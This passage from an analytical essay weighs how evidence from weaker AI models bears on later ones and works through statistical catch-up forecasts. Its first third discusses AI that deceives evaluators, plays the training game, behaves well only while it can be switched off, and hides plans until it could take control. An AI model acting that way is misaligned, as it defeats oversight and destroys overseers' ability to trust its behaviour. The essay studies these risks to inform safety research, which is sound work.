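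Karnofsky expects this problem to be temporary, because researchers will be able to study the dangerous abilities directly once models have them. He worries that by then companies may be moving too fast for the research to keep up. He therefore wants researchers to create early versions of the dangerous traits on purpose, while the models are still too weak to do much harm.

He describes another difficulty that better models won't remove. In Shakespeare's play, King Lear gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him until they have power over him. Similarly, developers can watch how an AI behaves while they can still switch it off, but they can't safely give it a real chance to take control to see what it does. An AI that understood this might behave well in every test.

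Ajeya Cotra uses a more extreme comparison in Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a supplement to her essay on AI takeover. Aliens with less advanced technology than ours learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years. They want to know whether the humans will conquer them, but they can experiment only on some mice from an earlier ship. Cotra thinks they would probably do better to reason from what they already believe than to extrapolate from the mice.

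She calls the comparison deliberately too extreme. She thinks there is significantly more hope of learning about takeover from small AI models, partly because their abilities, such as talking, are more like a human's than a mouse's abilities are.

Cotra also describes results that would change her mind. She expects a sufficiently capable model to "play the training game", which means doing whatever earns a high score, including deceiving the people who award the scores. She would be reassured if researchers could reliably predict when training won't lead a model to do what scores highest. For example, they might show that a model can recognise red, then correctly predict that rewarding it for approaching red objects will lead it to approach purple ones instead. Many such successes in different areas would suggest that they understood how the results of training depart from the highest-scoring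 behaviour.

This is a demanding standard, and Cotra expects most people to think such results would be very hard to produce. But researchers could try to meet it with existing models, so she hasn't made her view immune to evidence from them.

### Learning from the levels in between

Optimists reply that there will be many levels of capability between a mouse and a human. An AI failure today might mean that a hidden instruction on a web page tricks a model into leaking private data, while a failure at the other extreme might kill everyone. If capability rises gradually, developers will pass through many levels between the two. In hacking, for instance, models might match one of the best human experts, then a leading team, and later a national intelligence agency. At each level, developers could check which safety methods still worked. If the methods were failing, the harm would probably grow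 from one level to the next and give people some warning.

The weak point in this reply is that a model's ability to hide its intentions may also grow. Suppose models become good enough to conceal their plans at level X, but can't take over the world until a much higher level, Y. Researchers can study deceptive models only below X, because above it they can't tell which models are deceptive. But their methods have to work all the way up to Y. And if deceptive models wait for a better opportunity, there may be no small disasters between X and Y to act as a warning.

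Improving results can be hard to interpret. Imagine that researchers catch models deceiving them in 8% of tests at one capability level, and in 4%, 2% and 1% at the next three. If they always catch 80% of deceptions, the true rate has fallen from 10% to 1.25%. They would get the same results if the true rate had stayed at 10% and the share they caught had fallen from 80% to 10%. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed not to be doping because he hid it so well.

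Researchers can partly solve this by training some models to deceive and checking what share they catch at each capability level. If the share stayed near 80%, they would have good reason to think that deception was really becoming rarer. This wouldn't prove it, because a model that became deceptive on its own might hide it better than one trained to deceive.

A sudden change in how labs build AI would also disrupt the optimists' plan, since safety techniques that had worked on a long series of language models might not work on a different kind of system. Optimists can answer that if AGI needs a new method, it is probably further away and existing models are less dangerous. But labs might reach AGI by extending current methods or by finding a new one, and nobody knows how soon someone might find one.

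In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight traits that could help an AI escape human control. They asked whether each study measured the trait it claimed to, whether it covered the whole trait, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious limitations. The phrase is not an estimate of probability. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use.

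Researchers now have better AI models to test than when Karnofsky wrote. Six of the seven assessments of strategic deception in the review found some evidence for it, although Uuk and colleagues call two of those six speculative because of serious flaws. In most of the studies, researchers strongly prompted or guided the models, so it isn't clear how often models would deceive people without such encouragement.

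Uuk and colleagues are cautious about extending any of these results to later systems, because the studies tested language models and systems built on them, and future AI may work differently. A language model deceives people by writing something false, whereas an agent that carries out long plans might withhold data or tamper with its surroundings. Evidence that language models deceive therefore doesn't prove that such agents would. Uuk and colleagues recommend using their ratings to decide which traits to watch most closely.

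Here they apply the level-relative objection to evidence of danger, but elsewhere they use it to protect the theory that AI is dangerous. They write that weak findings in existing systems don't disconfirm the theory, because the danger may appear only at levels nobody has tested, and they call their results "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling". That is logically correct, but they don't say at what level good results would begin to count against the theory. Their remark that several of the traits are becoming stronger is more useful, because later studies can check it. If a trait stopped getting stronger while models kept improving, that would be a reason to worry less about it.

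### A premise that can't lose?

AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who fear AI of relying on a premise that no evidence could refute. When someone offers a reassuring comparison with the past, they answer that AI is different. AgentMa gives three examples:

| Reason to worry less | The usual answer |
|---|---|
| People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so they can control AI | Slaves had human goals and limited power, but a superintelligent AI would be more capable and more alien |
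| Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, so there is little reason to expect it of AI | A sufficiently intelligent system will find ways to do so that we can't foresee |
| Existing AI isn't rapidly improving itself, because progress depends on building more computing power | A slightly more capable system will find a way around that limit |

AgentMa thinks three habits protect the premise that future AI will be different. People put superintelligence outside every reference class, meaning any group of past cases we might compare it with. They assume that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. And because nobody has specified what the future system will be like, they can always think of another way it differs from a given example. No evidence can then count against the premise, and AgentMa blames this for well-informed people's estimates of the risk from AI ranging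 from 1% to 50%.

The charge of ignoring evidence is fair when the only difference anyone can name is greater intelligence. But the third row of the table shows that evidence can sometimes test the premise. AgentMa argues that AI isn't improving itself, since no company fires its programmers to buy computing power. That is a fixed-level claim, true of the models available in May 2026, and later models could make it false. METR's finding that progress on Anthropic's internal index has sped up is already relevant, though weak, evidence. People can also watch whether AI systems get around the shortage of computing power or are limited by it.

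The premise can't fully explain the spread of estimates either. If people ignore all new evidence, their disagreement will persist, but something else must have caused it in the first place.

AgentMa also argues that historians still can't agree on what ended slavery, even with full archives, so we should expect to do worse at predicting an unprecedented technology by reasoning alone. This is a good reason to distrust long chains of reasoning about superintelligence. But people can sometimes predict an outcome without agreeing on its causes. For example, METR's recent trend roughly predicted GPT-6 Astra's time horizon, even though researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributes to AI progress.

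In a reply to the post, Vivek S defends conceptual argument by saying that history can't answer some questions. The history of other technologies is a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but a poor guide to whether AI will automate all intellectual work, because it is much clearer how AI could do that than how electricity or television could have. Vivek S also sees no good alternative to conceptual thinking for questions such as how likely AI is to take power away from humanity.

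This seems right about electricity, since its history includes no machine that could do most office work. But a lack of better methods doesn't make conceptual arguments reliable, and Vivek S accepts that no approach is especially good. Besides using history and pure argument, researchers can experiment on existing AI systems, as Karnofsky and Cotra both suggest.

A comment on the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*, from an account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, turns AgentMa's argument around. It argues that if we know too little to call AI different from coerced populations, we also know too little to call it relevantly the same. It concludes that we should be very uncertain, and that uncertainty about a possible disaster is a reason for caution. The first point is correct, but it doesn't make every comparison equally bad. A comparison is better when we have some reason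 to think the same causes operate in both cases.

### A test of fair use

The level-relative objection is a fair response to evidence if the person who raises it can do four things:

1. **Name the cause that changes.** "It will be more intelligent" is too vague, because it would apply equally to every new model. "It will be able to hide its plans" is specific enough to investigate.
2. **Say at what level it changes.** The level has to be one that other people could recognise when a model reaches it. Otherwise the objector can move it each time a model arrives and nothing happens.
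3. **Say what we would see if it didn't change.** This gives both sides something to look for, and anyone who attaches probabilities to the possible results can work out how far each should move them.
4. **Accept the same reasoning when it hurts their own view.** If a weak model's good behaviour is uninformative, its bad behaviour may be too.

Patel uses the objection optimistically when he blames AI's weak economic effect on existing models' inability to learn on the job. He names a cause that is easy to turn into a recognisable level of capability. A company could give a model the same kind of work in its first week and again after six months, and check whether it had improved as much as a new employee would. If models passed this test but companies adopted them no faster, Patel would be wrong, and something else, such as lawyers and managers, would have to be causing the delay.

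The fourth condition is less comfortable for optimists, because a model that keeps learning after its release may also learn bad behavior after its safety tests. Anyone who dismisses today's disappointing economic results because later models will learn on the job should also be less reassured by today's safety results.

Ruthenis uses the idea to argue for pessimism. His argument meets the first condition well, because secret planning is a specific ability that could explain both danger and usefulness. It meets the second less well, because he expects the change to come when a lab moves beyond language models, and the reviewer of the essay complained that it isn't clear what still counts as one. Labs now train models to reason at length and connect them to tools, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the result is still a language model.

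This makes the third condition hard to apply. Ruthenis predicted that language models would remain safe at any size, and that they would never invent whole new fields of science by themselves. OpenAI has since reported that one of its models solved a Millennium Prize problem. A supporter can say the prediction still holds because that isn't a new field, or that such a model is no longer just a language model. In the second case, the argument implies that the model can plot in secret, so researchers should look for signs of this. If they found none, with methods that reliably caught models they had trained to deceive, that would be evidence against step 3.

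Ruthenis's essay is consistent on the fourth condition, because its case for fear is based on humans and it doesn't cite misbehaviour by language models. Pessimists who dismiss well-behaved models but treat deceptive ones as a warning need to justify the difference. They can partly justify it, because if a weak model can deceive people, stronger ones probably can too, whereas a weak model that never deceives anyone may simply be unable to. But this applies only to the ability to deceive. A deceptive weak model is no better evidence of what a stronger model would be inclined to do than an honest weak model that could have deceived people and didn't.

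## How much should evidence from earlier levels change an estimate for the next?

Someone who thinks the next level of AI will differ from earlier ones can give that a probability and revise it as results come in. Catch-up lags are a good test case because they are easy to count. Rivals took about 12 months to match GPT-4, three months each to match o1 and GPT-5, and perhaps one month to match Claude Mythos Preview on hacking tests. We want to know how long they will take to match the next level, and how confident we can be in that estimate.

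### Pooling the levels

We could assume that every level has the same true lag and average the four figures. Or we could treat the levels as unrelated, so that GPT-4's lag is no evidence about any other. Partial pooling is a compromise between these. The standard example concerns eight schools that coached pupils for the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American university entrance exam. The model in *An Objective Prior from a Scoring Rule* (2021) lets coaching have a different effect in each school, and has a separate parameter for how much the effects vary between schools. For AI levels, the same kind of model is

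$$\theta_i\sim N(\mu,\tau^2),\qquad y_i\sim N(\theta_i,s_i^2)$$

Here θ_i is the logarithm of the true lag at level i, y_i is our measurement of it, and s_i is the typical error in that measurement. N is a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution, μ is the average over all levels, and τ is how far a level typically lies from that average. We use logarithms because a lag can't be negative, and because going from three months to six seems about as big a change as going from six to 12. *Income, education, and other poverty-related variables* (2023) describes the two simple methods as the extremes of this model. If τ is zero, all levels share one lag, and as τ approaches infinity, the levels become unrelated.

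The natural logarithms of 12, 3, 3 and 1 are 2.48, 1.10, 1.10 and 0. Their mean is 1.17, which corresponds to a typical lag of 3.2 months. Their standard deviation is 1.02, which we can use as an estimate of τ if we treat the lags as exact. Since e to the power 1.02 is about 2.8, a level's lag is typically within a factor of about three of 3.2 months.

The lag for Mythos Preview is much less certain than the others. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) describes how to combine an uncertain measurement with the average. The average gets a weight of s²/(s² + τ²). If our one-month figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, s is 0.69 and the weight is 0.48/(0.48 + 1.04), or 0.32. The model's estimate of the lag would then be nearly a month and a half.

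To forecast a new level, we need to allow for the spread between levels as well as our uncertainty about the average. The variance of the forecast is

$$\tau^2+\frac{1}{\sum_j 1/(s_j^2+\tau^2)}$$

The second term is the uncertainty about μ. If researchers ran a thousand more tests on models at GPT-4's level, they would learn more exactly when rivals caught up, so s for that level would shrink towards zero. If they did this for all k levels, the second term would fall towards τ²/k, but the first would still be τ². Data from more levels would shrink the second term further but wouldn't reduce the first, because the levels themselves differ.

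In an example from medicine, Higgins and colleagues pooled 14 studies of how much worse people with eating disorders are at switching between tasks. The average deficit was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.18 to 0.55, so there was almost certainly a deficit on average. But the range for the true deficit in a new study was −0.12 to 0.84, which includes zero.

With four levels and exact lags, the standard deviation of our forecast is 1.02 × √(1 + 1/4), or 1.14. We estimated τ from only four numbers, so we use Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. With three degrees of freedom, an 80% range extends 1.64 standard deviations either way, which means dividing and multiplying 3.2 months by about 6.4. That range runs from two weeks to 21 months, and the 95% range runs from three days to ten years.

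These ranges may even be too narrow. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes a formula from Higgins and colleagues that uses two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies. With that formula, our 80% range would run from 11 days to 28 months. But they chose it for effects that researchers can only estimate, whereas release dates are public, so three degrees of freedom seems fair here.

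The table repeats the calculation for open-weight models, which have matched only three of the levels.

| | First rival | First open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Lags in months | 12, 3, 3, 1 | 16, 7, 8 |
| Typical lag | 3.2 months | 9.6 months |
| Estimate of τ | 1.02 | 0.44 |
| 80% range for the next level | 2 weeks to 21 months | 4 to 25 months |
| Chance of a match within a year | 0.83 | 0.64 |

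We can also use the last column to update our estimate while we wait. By mid-October 2026, six months after Mythos Preview appeared, no open-weight model had clearly matched it. From the earlier lags, we estimate a 0.23 chance of a match in the first six months and a 0.42 chance in the next six. Six months without a match should therefore lower our estimate of a match by April 2027 a little, from 0.64 to 0.54 (0.42/0.77).

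Our estimate of τ, 1.02, is the least certain number in this analysis. If the true lags follow a normal distribution on the log scale, the estimate is compatible with true values from about 0.6 to 3.8. *Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models* (2012) cites advice from the statistician Andrew Gelman to let the data determine the spread only when there are at least five groups. With fewer than three groups, the method he recommends doesn't produce a valid probability distribution. In simulations from *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters* (2019), the estimates became less biased as the number of groups rose.

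*Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) recommends using outside information about the spread when there are few groups. Its example is a researcher who knows from earlier studies that the spread is probably about 10, but could be anywhere from 5 to 20. An AI forecaster could similarly look at how much catch-up times have varied for other technologies, though choosing which technologies to include would take judgment.

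Pooling also assumes that the levels are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, we had no reason to expect a longer lag at one level than at another. That is doubtful here. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that the time open-weight models take to catch up has halved with each one, to 4.8 months in the latest. If that trend is real, the next lag should be shorter than average. Someone who raises the level-relative objection also denies that the levels are exchangeable, but expects a longer lag. Higgins and colleagues say we can still pool what is left after adjusting for a known difference, much as Pearl and Bareinboim adjust for age, but that doesn't help if no earlier level had the feature that worries the objector.

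### Allowing for a break

Allowing for a new cause is easier if we ask only whether rivals match a level within a year. They did so at all four levels, although Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 with only ten days to spare, and it is uncertain whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect after an unbroken record like this. His own example was the sunrise. Let p be the unknown chance of a match at each level, and suppose that at first every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After four matches, the probability of each value is proportional to p⁴, and the chance of a fifth match is the average of p under those new probabilities:

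$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^4\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^4\,dp}=\frac{1/6}{1/5}=\frac{5}{6}$$

In general, after s successes in n trials, Laplace's rule gives a forecast of (s + 1)/(n + 2), which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one failure to the record. The forecast of 0.83 happens to agree with the one from the lags, but it depends on this starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, adds only half a success and half a failure, which gives 4.5/5, or 0.90.

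Laplace's rule assumes that p is the same at every level. The objector thinks it may change at the next one, so suppose there is a 0.3 chance of a regime break, meaning a change in the causes that have let rivals catch up. The break might come from a much larger compute gap, for example, or from AI systems that speed up their owner's research. Suppose also that after a break, rivals have only a 0.2 chance of matching the new level within a year. The forecast becomes

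$$0.7\times\frac{5}{6}+0.3\times0.2=0.583+0.06=0.643$$

So the objection lowers the forecast from 0.83 to 0.64. When the year is over, we can use Bayes' rule to revise the chance that there was a break. If rivals matched the level, that chance is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.2}{0.643}=0.09$$

If they didn't, it is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times\frac{1}{6}}=\frac{0.24}{0.357}=0.67$$

A match therefore cuts the chance of a break from 0.3 to 0.09, and a failure raises it to 0.67. The two inputs, 0.3 and 0.2, are guesses, so we should check how the results change with other values.

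| Chance of a break | Chance of a match after a break | Forecast of a match | Chance of a break if matched | Chance of a break if not matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The forecast ranges from 0.52 to 0.77, so two people who accept the same record can reasonably disagree by up to 25 percentage points. But in every row, a match makes a break less likely and a failure makes it more likely, so evidence can count against the level-relative objection when it is stated in this form.

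If the objector is certain of a break, no evidence can change that view. The forecast would be 0.2 whatever happened at earlier levels, and the probability of a break would stay at 1 even if rivals matched the next level in a week. This is the reason for Cromwell's rule, a principle in statistics that we should never give a factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

After a match, an objector might move the predicted break to the following level and again give it a 0.3 chance, perhaps for a good new reason. But if every level has a 0.3 chance of a break, the chance of getting through four levels without one is 0.7⁴, or 24%, and the chance of getting through eight is 6%. A figure as high as 0.3 for each new level therefore becomes harder to defend as the record of matches grows.

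Open-weight models have a worse record. They matched two of the three earlier levels within a year, so Laplace's rule gives 3/5. With the same assumptions about a break, the forecast is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.06 = 0.48. If they then failed to match the next level within a year, the chance of a break would rise only to 0.46, because they had already missed that deadline once without a break.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, combined rival assumptions in a similar way to forecast when someone will build AGI. He treated each year of research since 1956 as a failed attempt. Laplace's rule would have given a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year, which he considered absurd. He started instead from much lower probabilities, based on how long other ambitious projects took. He also gave initial weights to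 several forecasting rules and adjusted them according to how well each rule had predicted the lack of AGI so far. In his central case, he gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, but he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

### What counts as one level?

We could just as well divide each of the four levels into five smaller ones. If rivals matched all 20 within a year, Laplace's rule would give 21/22, or 0.95, for the next level, although we would have no new evidence. Davidson found the same problem when forecasting AGI. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that researchers would build it in their first ten years was 83% if he counted every two years of research as one attempt, 91% if he counted every year, and 99% if he counted every month.

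But 0.95 is the forecast for a small level, which is only a fifth as big a step as before. To cover the same ground as one of the original levels, rivals would have to match five small ones in a row:

$$\frac{21}{22}\times\frac{22}{23}\times\frac{23}{24}\times\frac{24}{25}\times\frac{25}{26}=\frac{21}{26}=0.81$$

This is close to the original 0.83. Most of the apparent gain in confidence came from asking an easier question.

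Davidson's solution removes the remaining difference. He chooses the starting probability for a fixed stretch of time, so that it doesn't matter how many attempts the stretch contains. We can do the same with a fixed stretch of capability. Laplace's rule starts with a 1/2 chance of matching one original level. If we start with a 1/6 chance that a small level goes unmatched, and reduce it to 1/7 after one match, 1/8 after two and so on, the chance of matching the first five is

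$$\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{6}{7}\times\frac{7}{8}\times\frac{8}{9}\times\frac{9}{10}=\frac{1}{2}$$

After 20 matches, the chance of matching the next five is 25/26 × 26/27 × … × 29/30 = 25/30, or 5/6, as before.

The same reasoning applies to large jumps. If the next model is as big an advance as two of the original levels together, the forecast is 5/6 × 6/7, or 0.71. For an advance as big as four, it is 5/9, or 0.56. People who talk about "the next level" rarely say how big an advance they mean. On the ECI, the step from GPT-4 to o1 was more than twice as big as the step from o1 to GPT-5. A very large jump is also more likely than a moderate one to involve a new cause, so it should get a higher chance of a break.

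### Four matches, or one?

Laplace's rule treats the four matches as separate pieces of evidence about p, like four coin tosses, but they may have had the same causes. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leading lab makes an advance, and other labs work out how it was done and copy it. OpenAI set three of the four levels, so rivals may have matched those three partly because OpenAI's methods were easy to discover.

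Survey statisticians often count n correlated observations as a smaller number of independent ones, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, our four matches count as only 4/2.5, or 1.6. Laplace's rule then gives (1.6 + 1)/(1.6 + 2), or 0.72, and allowing for a break reduces this to 0.57.

This may be too cautious. If rivals caught up every time because methods leak, and methods will keep leaking, the next match has the same cause as the last four, so we should be confident of it. A shared cause is a problem mainly because it may disappear and end the pattern, and the 0.3 chance of a break already covers that. Someone who reduces the number of matches to 1.6 for this reason should also use a smaller chance of a break, to avoid counting the same doubt twice.

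### Choosing the record

Small changes to the record can have large effects. Rivals matched GPT-4 after 356 days. With a deadline of 11 months instead of a year, the record would be three out of four, and Laplace's rule would give 4/6, or 0.67. We could also start the clock earlier. SemiAnalysis notes that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so OpenAI had the model for about 19 months before a rival released its equal. (The rival presumably had its own model for some time before release too, so comparing release dates may be fairer.)

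The open-weight record is even easier to bend:

- Starting with o1, on the grounds that reasoning models began a new regime, leaves out the one miss. The record becomes two out of two, and the forecast rises from 0.60 to 0.75.
- If the ECI lags were too short by almost a factor of two, as the comparison of public and private tests in *How far behind are open models?* suggests, the true lags would be about 32, 14 and 16 months. Open-weight models would then have missed every deadline, and the forecast would be 1/5.

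At least the miss at GPT-4's level doesn't seem to be a quirk of the ECI. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML instead and also finds that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4.

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. The same event can belong to several groups of past cases, and the groups can give it different probabilities. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts its definition from Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) and illustrates it with a rodeo where only ten of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we count him as a spectator, 10% as a former Scout, and 33% as a Canadian. The group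 that fits him best contains nobody else.

A future AI model, like Alfred, can belong to several groups at once. It may be a frontier model, a model its developer sells to only a few customers, and a model that other AI systems largely designed. Frontier models have a record of four matches out of four, but we have few or no cases from the other two groups. Members of a narrower group have more in common with the model we care about, but there are fewer of them.

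Roth and Tolbert think statistics alone can't solve this problem for a single forecast, but they are more hopeful about people who make many. If two forecasting methods often disagree, we can check what happened in the cases where they did, which will show that at least one method is wrong and how to improve it. AI forecasters could do this by predicting many smaller events, such as when rivals will match the leader on each of 50 tests. This would show sooner whose assumptions were better, but the results would be closely related to one another, and a method that worked for small steps might still fail on a large one.

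Before looking at the results, a forecaster should write down which levels count, which test decides a match and what the deadline is. They should also try a few reasonable alternatives to these choices. If the forecast stays between 0.6 and 0.8, the choices don't matter much, but if it ranges from 0.2 to 0.75, as it does for open-weight models, the record is not enough to answer the question.

### Has progress stalled?

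We can treat a claim of stagnation the same way. The best ECI score rose by about three points a year from March 2023 to June 2024, then by 26 a year until December 2024, 11 a year until August 2025, and 16 a year until September 2026. If we call a period slow when the score rose by less than five points a year, one of the four was slow, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 2/6, or 0.33, that the next one will be slow.

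Now suppose there is a 0.2 chance that AI has reached a real limit, and that if it has, the next period has a 0.9 chance of being slow. The overall chance of a slow period is

$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times\frac{1}{3}=0.18+0.267=0.447$$

If the next period is slow, the chance of a real limit rises to 0.18/0.447, or 0.40. A second slow period would raise it to 0.59. If the next period isn't slow, the chance falls to 0.04. One disappointing year should therefore make us take a limit more seriously without convincing us, because slow periods can have other causes. SemiAnalysis attributes the slow period in 2023 and 2024 mostly to OpenAI trying to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of smarter.

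The result again depends on where we divide the record. If we join the first two periods, the best score rose by about 17 points in 21 months, or between nine and ten points a year. That would leave three periods, none of them slow, and Laplace's rule would give a chance of only 1/5 that the next one will be slow. Someone who says that progress has stalled should therefore name the index, the length of the period and the rate that counts as slow before the next models come out.
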